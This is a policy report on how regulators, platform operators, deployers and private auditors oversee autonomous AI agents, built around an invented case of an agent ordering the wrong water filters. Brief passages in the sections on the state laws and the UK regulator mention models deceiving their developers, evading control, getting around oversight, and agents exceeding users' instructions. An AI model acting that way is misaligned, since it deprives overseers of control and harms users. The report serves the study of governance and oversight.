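# Governing autonomous AI agents through public regulation and private auditing

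## The parties around an AI agent and what each can observe

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using software tools and acting on other computer systems with little human direction. People use agents to research a subject, fill in forms, place orders and run routine office work. Governments are starting to regulate agents, and the companies that build and host them also monitor them, as do outside auditing firms. None of these bodies sees everything an agent does, so dividing oversight among them is a practical problem as well as a legal one.

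Definitions of an AI agent vary. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products as of the end of 2025, used stricter criteria. A product had to work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own in pursuit of a broad goal, cope with vague instructions, and be able to change something outside the conversation.

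That last ability separates an agent from a chatbot. In Luitel's (2026) *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, a chatbot asked for a shirt under $30 suggests one and waits, whereas an agent can use the shopper's account and complete the purchase. An agent can therefore do harm directly, while a chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only when a person acts on it.

### A wrong order

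In an invented case, Ana has bought a new water jug and writes to a shopping agent: "Order filters for my new jug." When she signed up, she set one rule, that the agent must ask her before spending more than $50. A household-services company offers the agent to its members. It built the agent on another firm's platform, using a language model that a third firm trained. The agent searches Ana's past orders, finds the filters for her old jug and buys three packs from an online shop for $46 with her stored card, but they do not fit the new jug.

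How much Ana could have done about this depends on the agent's level of autonomy, or how far its designers let it work without her. Scales of autonomy are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea machines. A scale by Feng and colleagues has five levels, each named for the role left to the user.

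| Level | User's role | Ana's filters at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Ana does the shopping; the agent compares two filters when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and Ana can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks which jug she means; she can redirect it but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses, and contacts her only when it is stuck or when an action needs her consent |
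| 5 | Observer | The agent orders; she can read its log or switch it off |

Ana's agent works at level 4. Staufer and colleagues placed chat assistants mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Agents that businesses build on enterprise platforms often ran at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. One product can also span several levels. ChatGPT Agent answers questions and acts on websites through the same chat window, so its users may not anticipate which request will trigger a real transaction.

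These scales differ on whether autonomy is tied to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, describes a scale by Morris and colleagues on which autonomy rises as AI systems become more capable. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a separate design decision. On their view, a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. If they are right, a regulator could cap an agent's autonomy without capping its abilities. But the autonomy level alone is a weak guide to risk. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that needs only a quick click of approval can be about as dangerous as a level 5 agent. In Ana's case, the mistake was about the goods, so her rule about price didn't trigger even a request for approval.

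### Who could have seen it, and when

The developer is the firm that trained the model. The platform operator runs the service on which others build, host or distribute agents. The household-services company is the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work for its own purposes or its customers. Ana is the user. The shop is an affected outsider, which bears some of the consequences but had no say in how the agent works. A regulator is a public authority that sets and enforces rules, and a third-party auditor is an outside body that checks an AI system or company against stated criteria and reports the result. One firm can fill several of these roles, and real cases can involve more parties. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) adds the makers of extensions, and warns that accountability becomes diffuse unless someone defines who is responsible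 for what.

| Moment | Who could see what | Who could have stopped what |
|---|---|---|
| Months before: testing | The developer sees how the model behaves in mock shops; an auditor sees this if the developer lets it in | The developer could have held back or corrected a model that prefers old orders to new instructions |
| Set-up | The deployer sees the order history and card it connects; the platform operator sees which tools the agent has | Either could have required consent to the item as well as the price |
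| Request | Ana, the deployer and the platform operator can see her words; the developer's servers process them | Ana could have given the jug's model number |
| Choice of filters | The platform's log records each step; Ana sees the steps only if the agent displays them | Anyone watching live with a stop button |
| Checkout | The shop and the card company see an ordinary order and an ordinary charge | The platform operator, by holding every payment for approval; the shop, only if it had Ana's limits to check against |
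| Delivery | Ana sees the wrong filters | Nobody; she can only seek a refund |
| Complaint | The regulator and the auditor learn of the case, if anyone reports it | Either could help prevent the next such order |

The platform and the business customer, the two companies in the middle of the chain, cannot fully see each other's contribution to an agent. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on HubSpot's Breeze platform as a joint product of this kind. The platform cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the underlying model.

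The retailer is in a worse position because it holds only the order. In Luitel's shirt example, where the agent buys against instructions, the agent provider holds the instruction and the payment service holds the charge. Each party's record may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task. Luitel proposes attaching a task reference to every request and tying it to a signed record of what the user allowed.

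Payment firms already have part of this in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google launched in 2025. Under AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user who will be absent when the purchase is made signs her conditions in advance, and the shop must check the basket against them in ordinary, predictable code before it completes the sale. This check would have helped Ana only if her conditions named the jug or the exact filter. A condition of "filters, under $50" would have let the order through. The agent must also repeat back what it thinks it is supposed to buy, and Ana might have caught the mistake then. AP2 doesn't specify how long each company must keep its records or how anyone retrieves them in a dispute. The law may not help her either. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Goodwin, interprets the US rules on electronic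 transfers as presuming consent once a consumer has given an agent her credentials, even if the agent exceeds her intentions.

### Monitoring before, during and after

Finding a fault costs least before release, but tests at that stage cannot include Ana's order history. Brookings' *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* argues more generally that many test methods were developed for static or narrow models and work poorly for systems that act over time. Much of an agent's behaviour also comes from its tools, its memory and the software around the model. Yet Staufer and colleagues found that only four of the 30 products had a system card (a developer's published account of its safety tests) for the agent itself.

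Watching the agent's actions live is the only form of monitoring that could have stopped this order once the agent had begun. It includes approval requests, automatic alerts and a stop button, and it requires attention. Twenty of the 30 products documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and the one from Browser Use, did not let users take part until the task was finished.

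Logs come too late to help Ana, but they can show a pattern, such as forty other members who also received filters for a jug they no longer own. If Ana waits 45 days to complain, though, the logs may already have been deleted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some approved customers an arrangement with no storage.

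Incident investigators try to establish why one event happened. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors (training, standing instructions, the code around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information available) and cognitive errors (observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly). All three fit Ana's case. The deployer's code may have ranked past orders above the request, the order history was out of date, and the agent may have failed to register that "new" ruled out the old filters. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs the full inputs, the model's written reasoning, the exact version in use and the contents of the shopping basket before and after. Different companies hold this information, and some of it, such as account settings, may be available only from Ana.

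### Evaluation, audit, certification and assurance

An evaluation measures what an agent does, such as how many of 100 test orders it gets right. An audit compares such evidence, along with records and procedures, against stated criteria, such as a requirement that the agent confirm the item before it pays. Certification turns the result into a formal claim that others can act on. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) uses the term to cover making, verifying and revoking claims about an agent, such as which tools it can access. Assurance covers all work that gives outsiders grounds for confidence, whether or not it ends in a certificate.

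A certificate is evidence only about what it covers. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, for which a developer submits an agent with evidence that it stays at or below a given level of autonomy. An outside body then runs its own private tests, and any later change to the agent's tools or environment can void the result. If the agent was certified before the deployer connected it to Ana's order history, that change may well have voided the certificate. Existing certificates mostly concern things other than autonomy. Staufer and colleagues found outside testing documented for three of 30 products, while 25 documented some compliance standard, such as SOC 2, which covers a service company's security controls. Passing SOC 2 is good evidence about how the deployer protects Ana's card number, but not about whether she will get the right filters.

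Internal reviewers work for the company under review and can usually see more than outside reviewers. Outside reviewers have more distance from the company but often depend on it for access. An audit firm that relies on fees from the companies it audits also has a reason to please them. Some proposals therefore change who appoints the auditor. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private assessor of AI systems that a public authority designates and can remove. In a regulatory market, government sets the required outcomes and licenses competing private bodies to achieve them.

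### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, start from trust between people, where A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does. With AI, they argue, trust always concerns a particular "contract", an expectation about behaviour that can be stated explicitly. Ana may trust the agent to respect her spending limit but not to tell one jug from another. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends on whether the agent in fact keeps to the contract. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done*, concludes from this that the user decides whether to grant trust, and that builders can only offer her a justification for it.

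A user's reliance on an agent is what they delegate to it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. A person may rely on a system they distrust because they have to use it.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose Ana trusts the agent because its page carries a badge reading "independently monitored". Her trust is warranted if the monitoring catches wrong orders and the badge would disappear if the monitoring lapsed. If the deployer would display the badge regardless, her trust is unwarranted, even in a month when the agent makes no mistakes.

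A little arithmetic shows why more trust is not good in itself. Say that letting an order through unchecked saves Ana time worth $2, that a wrong order costs her $40, and that checking would catch every error. Skipping the check pays on average only when

error rate × $40 < $2,

that is, when the agent gets fewer than one order in twenty wrong. At an error rate of 10%, a badge that persuades her to stop checking costs her an average of $2 per order. At 1%, a needless suspicion that keeps her checking costs her $1.60. Researchers call the first mistake misuse, or over-reliance, and the second disuse.

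Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures and concluded that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on lawyers' use of AI, gives a measure that does: how often a person accepts correct output, and how often they catch incorrect output. Someone who approves everything scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

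Perceived oversight is a user's belief that someone competent is watching the agent and can step in. Perceived control is a user's sense that she can direct, stop or correct the agent, whether or not she actually can. Ana's $50 rule is an example of customisation, in which the user sets an agent's rules, limits or level of autonomy. The agent's use of her past orders is personalisation, in which an agent adapts to a user based on data about her. Here personalisation produced the error, and customisation may have made Ana feel safer than she was, because her rule limited the cost of each unapproved order but not its contents.

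### Two questions and the evidence for them

Ana's case raises two questions. How do regulators, third-party auditors and platform operators divide the work of monitoring agents, and how could they divide it better? Does people's trust in an agent depend on the oversight they believe is in place and how far they can customise it?

Legal texts establish who has a duty or a power in the division of work, but not whether anyone carries out the duty or uses the power. Formal models show which behaviour follows from assumed incentives, so they are only as good as those assumptions. Measured audit regimes provide real error rates, which apply to AI agents only to the extent that agents resemble what was audited. Case reports prove that a failure can happen and show how it was discovered, but they don't establish how common it is. Observations of deployed agents describe products at a particular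 time, often using what companies choose to publish. The Index by Staufer and colleagues, for example, relies on public information and may miss tests that a company did not disclose.

Surveys about trust record what people say they want, usually when they have nothing at stake. In an experiment, researchers can isolate the effect of a badge or a spending limit by showing it to a random half of the participants. But if the agent in the experiment is never wrong, the result cannot show whether the added trust made participants worse at catching mistakes.

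## What public rules require of those who build and run agents

Governments already regulate AI agents, mostly through laws they wrote for other purposes. The EU treats an agent like any other AI system. California and New York regulate the companies that develop the largest models. Data protection and consumer law apply to an agent much as they apply to a website. Singapore and the US standards body NIST have addressed agents directly, but compliance is voluntary.

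| Text | Does it bind? | Whom it covers | Who enforces it | Does it name agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, in stages up to 2030 | Companies that sell or use AI systems; developers of general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Only in a list of technical codes |
| Singapore's agentic framework | No | Organisations that build or use agents | Nobody | Yes |
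| NIST's agent initiative | No | Nobody; it prepares standards | Nobody | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | The state attorney general | No, but it covers unsupervised conduct by a model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | The state attorney general | No |
| UK data protection law | Yes | Any organisation that handles personal data | The Information Commissioner's Office | No; a code with implications for agents is in preparation |
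| Air Canada ruling | Only on the two parties | One airline and one customer | A Canadian small-claims tribunal | No; it concerned a chatbot |

### Agents under the EU AI Act

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that a typical agent counts as an AI system because it contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, uses the phrase "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that assessment bodies use to specify which technologies they want to examine. The listing creates no duty for anyone who builds or runs an agent.

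Most duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in a professional capacity. The Act has no separate role for platform operators, so their role depends on what they sell. A platform that sells a finished agent under its own name is the provider. If the household-services company offers Ana's shopping agent under its own brand, that company is the provider and the platform is its supplier. Ana has no duties because the Act exempts personal use.

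The Act's requirements start on different dates, several of which the July amendments pushed back:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring |
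| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Ana's agent is subject to the first of these. Enforcement began on the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An agent that may deal with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, even when it is one of several agents working together, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). It adds that a provider that cannot predict whom its agent will meet must build in disclosure for every situation where contact with a person is reasonably likely. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*,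 guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists "I am a digital assistant" among the notices that are too vague to be adequate.

AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* points out that no such notice is required when an agent interacts only with another machine. Ana's agent could therefore use an automated checkout without identifying itself, but would have to do so if it asked a shop assistant which filter fits. The rule protects people from mistaking software for a person, but doesn't address wrong orders.

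### High-risk agents, from design to incident report

The Act's duties on human oversight, monitoring and incident reports apply only to high-risk systems. The uses it lists as high-risk include hiring, education, credit scoring, access to public benefits, critical infrastructure and policing, but not shopping.

A general-purpose agent can do many of these things, whether or not its makers intended it to. In May 2026 the European Commission consulted on how to classify such products in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to the law firm William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, under the draft a company that markets a product for broad use cannot escape the high-risk rules just by excluding risky uses in its terms of service. The product's examples and marketing must also be consistent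 with the exclusion.

Suppose that in 2028 the platform operator launches a hiring agent under its own name, and the household-services company starts using it to read applications and rank applicants. The platform operator is now the provider, and the household-services company is the deployer.

Article 14 requires the platform operator to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Whoever oversees it must be able to understand its limits, notice odd behaviour, guard against trusting its output too readily, override a ranking and stop the agent. The measures must be proportionate to the risk, the context and the agent's level of autonomy. The article does not require human approval of every action. An agent at level 5 of Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user only observes, could probably comply if the observer had the skill and the time to step in.

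The household-services company must supply that observer. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out deployers' duties, requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the agent, tell its workers' representatives about the agent before using it, and inform applicants that an AI system is involved. It must keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them.

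Suppose a manager then notices that the agent has rejected every applicant over 55. A breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, as do deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company must suspend the agent and immediately inform the platform operator, then the authorities. Under Article 73, the platform operator must report the incident once it establishes a likely link to the agent, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

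Article 72 requires the platform operator to monitor the agent without waiting for such a call. The operator must collect and analyse data on how the agent performs throughout its life, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these monitoring plans.

Articles 72 and 73 will have little practical effect before December 2027. The amendments did not postpone them, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are postponed. Even after the duties start, a high-risk agent that was already on the market will be exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model with a newer one, as developers often do, would count as a significant change.

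Who supervises the hiring agent depends on who made its model. The AI Office alone supervises most systems whose model and software come from the same company or group. If the platform operator built its agent on another firm's model, a national authority supervises it. A national authority supervises the household-services company in both cases. The AI Office can inspect premises, order access to a system, require a company to preserve data and appoint outside auditors to help. When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a case, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

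The Act already places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help put it in this group, and that its developer must then consider agentic use when managing risks. These duties would cover the model Ana's agent runs on if it is capable enough, but they concern harm on a much larger scale than a $46 order for the wrong filters.

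### Singapore's framework and NIST's initiative

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. It describes good practice in four areas: limiting an agent's risks before it starts work, making people meaningfully accountable for it, putting technical controls in place, and helping users use it responsibly.

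The framework's advice is more specific to agents than anything in the AI Act. An organisation should give an agent only the tools and data it needs, and should be able to trace the agent's actions to an identity unique to that agent. It should decide in advance which actions need human approval, such as payments and permanent deletions. The framework also suggests letting users set their own limits, such as a cap on the size of a purchase, like Ana's $50 rule.

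Singapore's framework is guidance, so an organisation can ignore it without breaking any law, though the country's existing laws still apply to any harm an agent does. Kroehl (2026), whose company builds identity systems for agents, therefore overstates the framework in *Trust Without Trusting* by writing that it "requires" each agent to carry a verifiable identity.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation started the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols for agents to work together, and research on agents' security and identity. A related concept paper, as Kroehl summarises it, identifies the problem that companies often run agents under generic service accounts, with no dedicated identity or controls. When something goes wrong, the record may show that "the ordering system" bought the filters,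 but not which agent did so or on whose authority.

NIST cannot fine a company for ignoring its standards. Those standards can become binding if a regulator adopts them or a customer writes them into a contract, but NIST's initiative has not yet produced anything for deployers to comply with.

### Large developers in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such a model must publish a report on it at release. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The developer therefore writes much of its own standard, and the attorney general can sue if the developer departs from it.

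The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One of the listed routes describes an agent out of control, though it doesn't use the word "agent". It covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, commits a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime, such as theft or extortion, if a person did it.

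Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The reportable incidents are few:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
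- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model against its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

An agent that broke into another company's servers and injured nobody might well fall outside all four.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also requires yearly outside audits.

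The state laws' maximum fine of $1 million is small for a company with a turnover of $500 million, at 0.2% of that turnover. The EU's maximum for the same company is about fifteen times higher, and it rises with turnover above that level, while the American limits stay fixed. The state laws probably work more through publicity than through fines, since journalists, employees and customers can read a developer's published framework and hold the developer to it.

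Neither state law puts duties on the platform operator or the deployer as such, so the household-services company could connect Ana's card to a badly tested agent without breaking either law.

### How older laws reach agents

UK data protection law has no such threshold. It covers any organisation that handles personal data, such as Ana's order history and payment details. The main duties fall on the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data. A "processor", which handles data on a controller's instructions, has fewer duties. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

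On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten large AI developers, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to do so. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator had also asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments in which agents reportedly got around protections. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

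The regulator did not need a law about agents to make these enquiries. They also show how far it depends on the companies to tell it what their agents did, even though it has power over what they do with personal data.

The same announcement opened a six-week call for evidence, which closed on 20 November. The call's six themes included security, logging and who counts as the controller (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). It contained 30 requests, some of them about tamper-evident logs (records that reveal any later alteration) and six-part identifiers for agents (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). Answering was voluntary, but the evidence will feed into a statutory code. The ICO's *Next steps* commits the regulator to this code, which will cover AI and automated decisions and have implications for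 agents.

People can also bring private claims against those who run agents. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man had booked flights after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had told him that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket, but the airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, ruled that out. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that the customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

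The decision does not bind other courts and would give Ana only limited help. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a false statement that the customer relied on. Nobody told Ana anything false. Her agent misread an instruction and acted on it, so she would have to argue that the household-services company provided a poor service. The tribunal's refusal to treat software as a separate party from the company using it would still be relevant to her case.

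### Duties by party

| Party | Already in force | Starting later | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | EU: manage the risks of the most capable models and report serious incidents. California: publish a safety framework and report critical incidents in 15 days | New York: report critical incidents in 72 hours | NIST: help to draft standards |
| Platform operator | EU: build in disclosure, if it sells the agent under its own name. UK: protect personal data | EU, high-risk agents it sells: design for human oversight, monitor after sale, report serious incidents | Singapore: limit tools and give each agent an identity |
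| Deployer | UK: protect personal data. General law: answer for what it tells customers | EU, high-risk agents: assign a competent overseer, monitor, suspend, report, keep logs for six months | Singapore: set points for human approval |
| Third-party auditor | EU: help the AI Office when appointed | EU: assess some high-risk systems before sale | None |
| User | None for personal use | None | Singapore: learn what the agent can and cannot do |

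### Do these rules miss chains of agents?

Some critics think rules of this kind do not suit agents at all. BBB National Programs, a US non-profit that runs industry self-regulation schemes, argues in *Agentic AI Demands a New Governance Playbook* that most frameworks assume a static system under constant human control. This concern is greater when agents hand work to one another. The organization wants continuous evaluation in place of periodic audits, and a separate identity and audit trail for every agent.

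Suppose the hiring agent receives a reference letter in Polish and sends it to a translation agent it found in a public directory. Neither the platform operator nor the employer has heard of the company that runs the translation agent. It mistranslates "never late" as "often late", and the applicant drops to the bottom of the list. The hiring agent ranked her sensibly based on the text it had, and the translation agent is usually accurate, so testing either agent alone might have found nothing wrong.

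Those who think existing law is enough would reply that the applicant still knows who is responsible. The employer used the system, the platform operator sold it, and neither can shift the blame to the software, as Air Canada found. The AI Act also partly covers groups of systems. The Commission's draft guidelines would treat an agent that coordinates other agents toward a high-risk decision, together with those agents, as one high-risk system, so a company could not escape its duties by splitting the work. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs. In July, the European Union made breaches of that duty finable.

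This reply is convincing about liability but weaker about finding out what happened. The written agreement assumes that the provider chose its suppliers in advance, whereas here the agent chose one while it was working. On a strict reading, the Act bars the platform operator from letting a high-risk agent do that, but the Act isn't explicit. The duty to keep logs for six months covers only logs under the deployer's control, and the translation company may keep its own for 30 days or not at all. Neither agent has to tell the other what it is or for whom it acts. The "identifiable company" can also be hard to identify. The ICO had to ask the industry who the controller is.

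The gap is wider outside the high-risk category, where the AI Act requires no written agreement and sets no minimum period for keeping logs. Ana's order passed through at least four companies, and any of them could lawfully have deleted its part of the record before she complained. New rules on agents would therefore add most by requiring identities and shared records along the chain. A new liability rule would add less, because a court can usually find a company to hold responsible once someone can show what the agents did.

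## Laws and schemes that rely on private auditors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue for regulatory markets in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would set the required results and make every AI company in the regulated group buy regulation from a licensed private firm of its choice.

Suppose a government decides that shopping agents may buy the wrong item in at most one of every 200 orders. One licensed regulator might require its clients' agents to confirm each item before they pay. Another might run thousands of mock orders a month and waive confirmation for agents that pass. The household-services company that offers Ana her agent would choose between the regulators on price and convenience. Officials would count wrong orders among each regulator's clients and revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients kept missing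 the target.

Under self-regulation, an industry sets its own targets, and a company that dislikes them can usually leave the scheme. Under direct inspection, officials write the detailed rules and check compliance, so the government has to hire people who understand the technology about as well as the companies do. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can keep up with the technology this way, and expect competition between private regulators to produce better methods. These regulators would have more power than ordinary auditors because they would write the detailed rules as well as check compliance.

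Companies may pick the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by supervising the regulators, but it can do so only if it can measure the results of their regulation. Agents' everyday failures, such as wrong orders, are frequent and easy to count. But a model may contribute to a disaster only once or never, and until it does, a careless regulator has the same clean record as a careful one. The proposal therefore suits everyday failures better than the catastrophic risks that concern most American lawmakers.

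### The arrangements of 2026

Several American arrangements from 2026 give private auditors a role, though none is a full regulatory market. Illinois requires audits of a few companies. California regulates auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. The White House Accord is a set of voluntary commitments, and AIUC-1 is a private certificate for AI agents.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House Accord | AIUC-1 |
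|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company have an audit? | Yes, yearly from 2028, if it is a large developer | No | No, but six companies have agreed to hire auditors | No |
| Who picks and pays the auditor? | The developer | The company that wants the audit | The company | The company that wants the certificate |
| What does the auditor check? | Whether the developer follows the law and its own safety framework | A system's risks, or a company's controls for complying with state law | Probably internal controls; minimum standards are due in January 2027 | An agent's safeguards, and its behaviour in tests |
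| What access does the auditor get? | All materials reasonably necessary | Whatever the contract allows | No legal right of access | Whatever the scheme and the contract require |
| Who sees the report? | The developer; the state and the public get a redacted copy | The company | No legal duty to publish | The company; customers see the certificate |
| What follows a failure? | Fines, if the attorney general sues | Nothing automatic for the company; a bad auditor can lose its status | No legal penalty under the Accord | No certificate |
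| Is an agent's behaviour in scope? | Only where it could be catastrophic | It can be, if the company asks | It depends on the standards | Yes |

### Illinois: a yearly audit of the largest developers

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The requirement applies to companies that meet the same size thresholds as in California's SB 53. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

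The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a safety framework and a report on each new model, as California's law does. The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviation. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have the authority to do their job. But the developer again writes much of its own standard, so an auditor could give a clean report to a company that set itself easy rules and followed them.

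The developer picks and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The law does not limit how many years one firm may audit the same client, so an auditor that displeases a developer can still lose future income. The auditor's report must list the staff involved, explain the method and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

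The law gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including full versions of anything the developer has published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read these on its premises, and may restrict notes and copies. The law does not mention a right to run tests on the model. A developer could argue that "materials" means only documents, and that the company's own test results are sufficient for the audit.

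Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy, and DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. Another clause exempts full reports held by the two offices from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected the state to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit. But because the developer makes the redactions first, it could remove an embarrassing passage before officials see the report.

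A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can sue. A critical audit does not stop a company from releasing or running a model. It mainly serves as evidence for the attorney general and anyone who reads the public copy.

The law covers some conduct by agents. Its definition of catastrophic risk, much like California's, includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The framework must also cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. An auditor would therefore have reason to ask how a developer supervises the agents that write its code.

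Like the California and New York laws, the Illinois law generally does not cover Ana's order or the companies that sold her the agent. It also excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. An agent always combines a model with other software, so after a more serious accident the parties could argue at length about which was at fault.

### California: a designation and a register

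Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. Neither requires an AI company to have an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) calls them "new audit requirements". SB 813's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes its framework as voluntary in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

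SB 813 was at first closer to a regulatory market. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, the attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time. Each body would have submitted its own plan for reducing risks, including those from a model's autonomy, and could have withdrawn a certificate from a system that fell short. Companies would have had a strong reason to take part, because if a certified system injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise.

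By June 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) explains that the bill instead proposed a state commission that would write two sets of standards for AI systems. One set would have covered compliance with state law, and the other would have rewarded systems that substantially exceeded it. The committee called the bodies that would assess this second set "effectively super-auditors".

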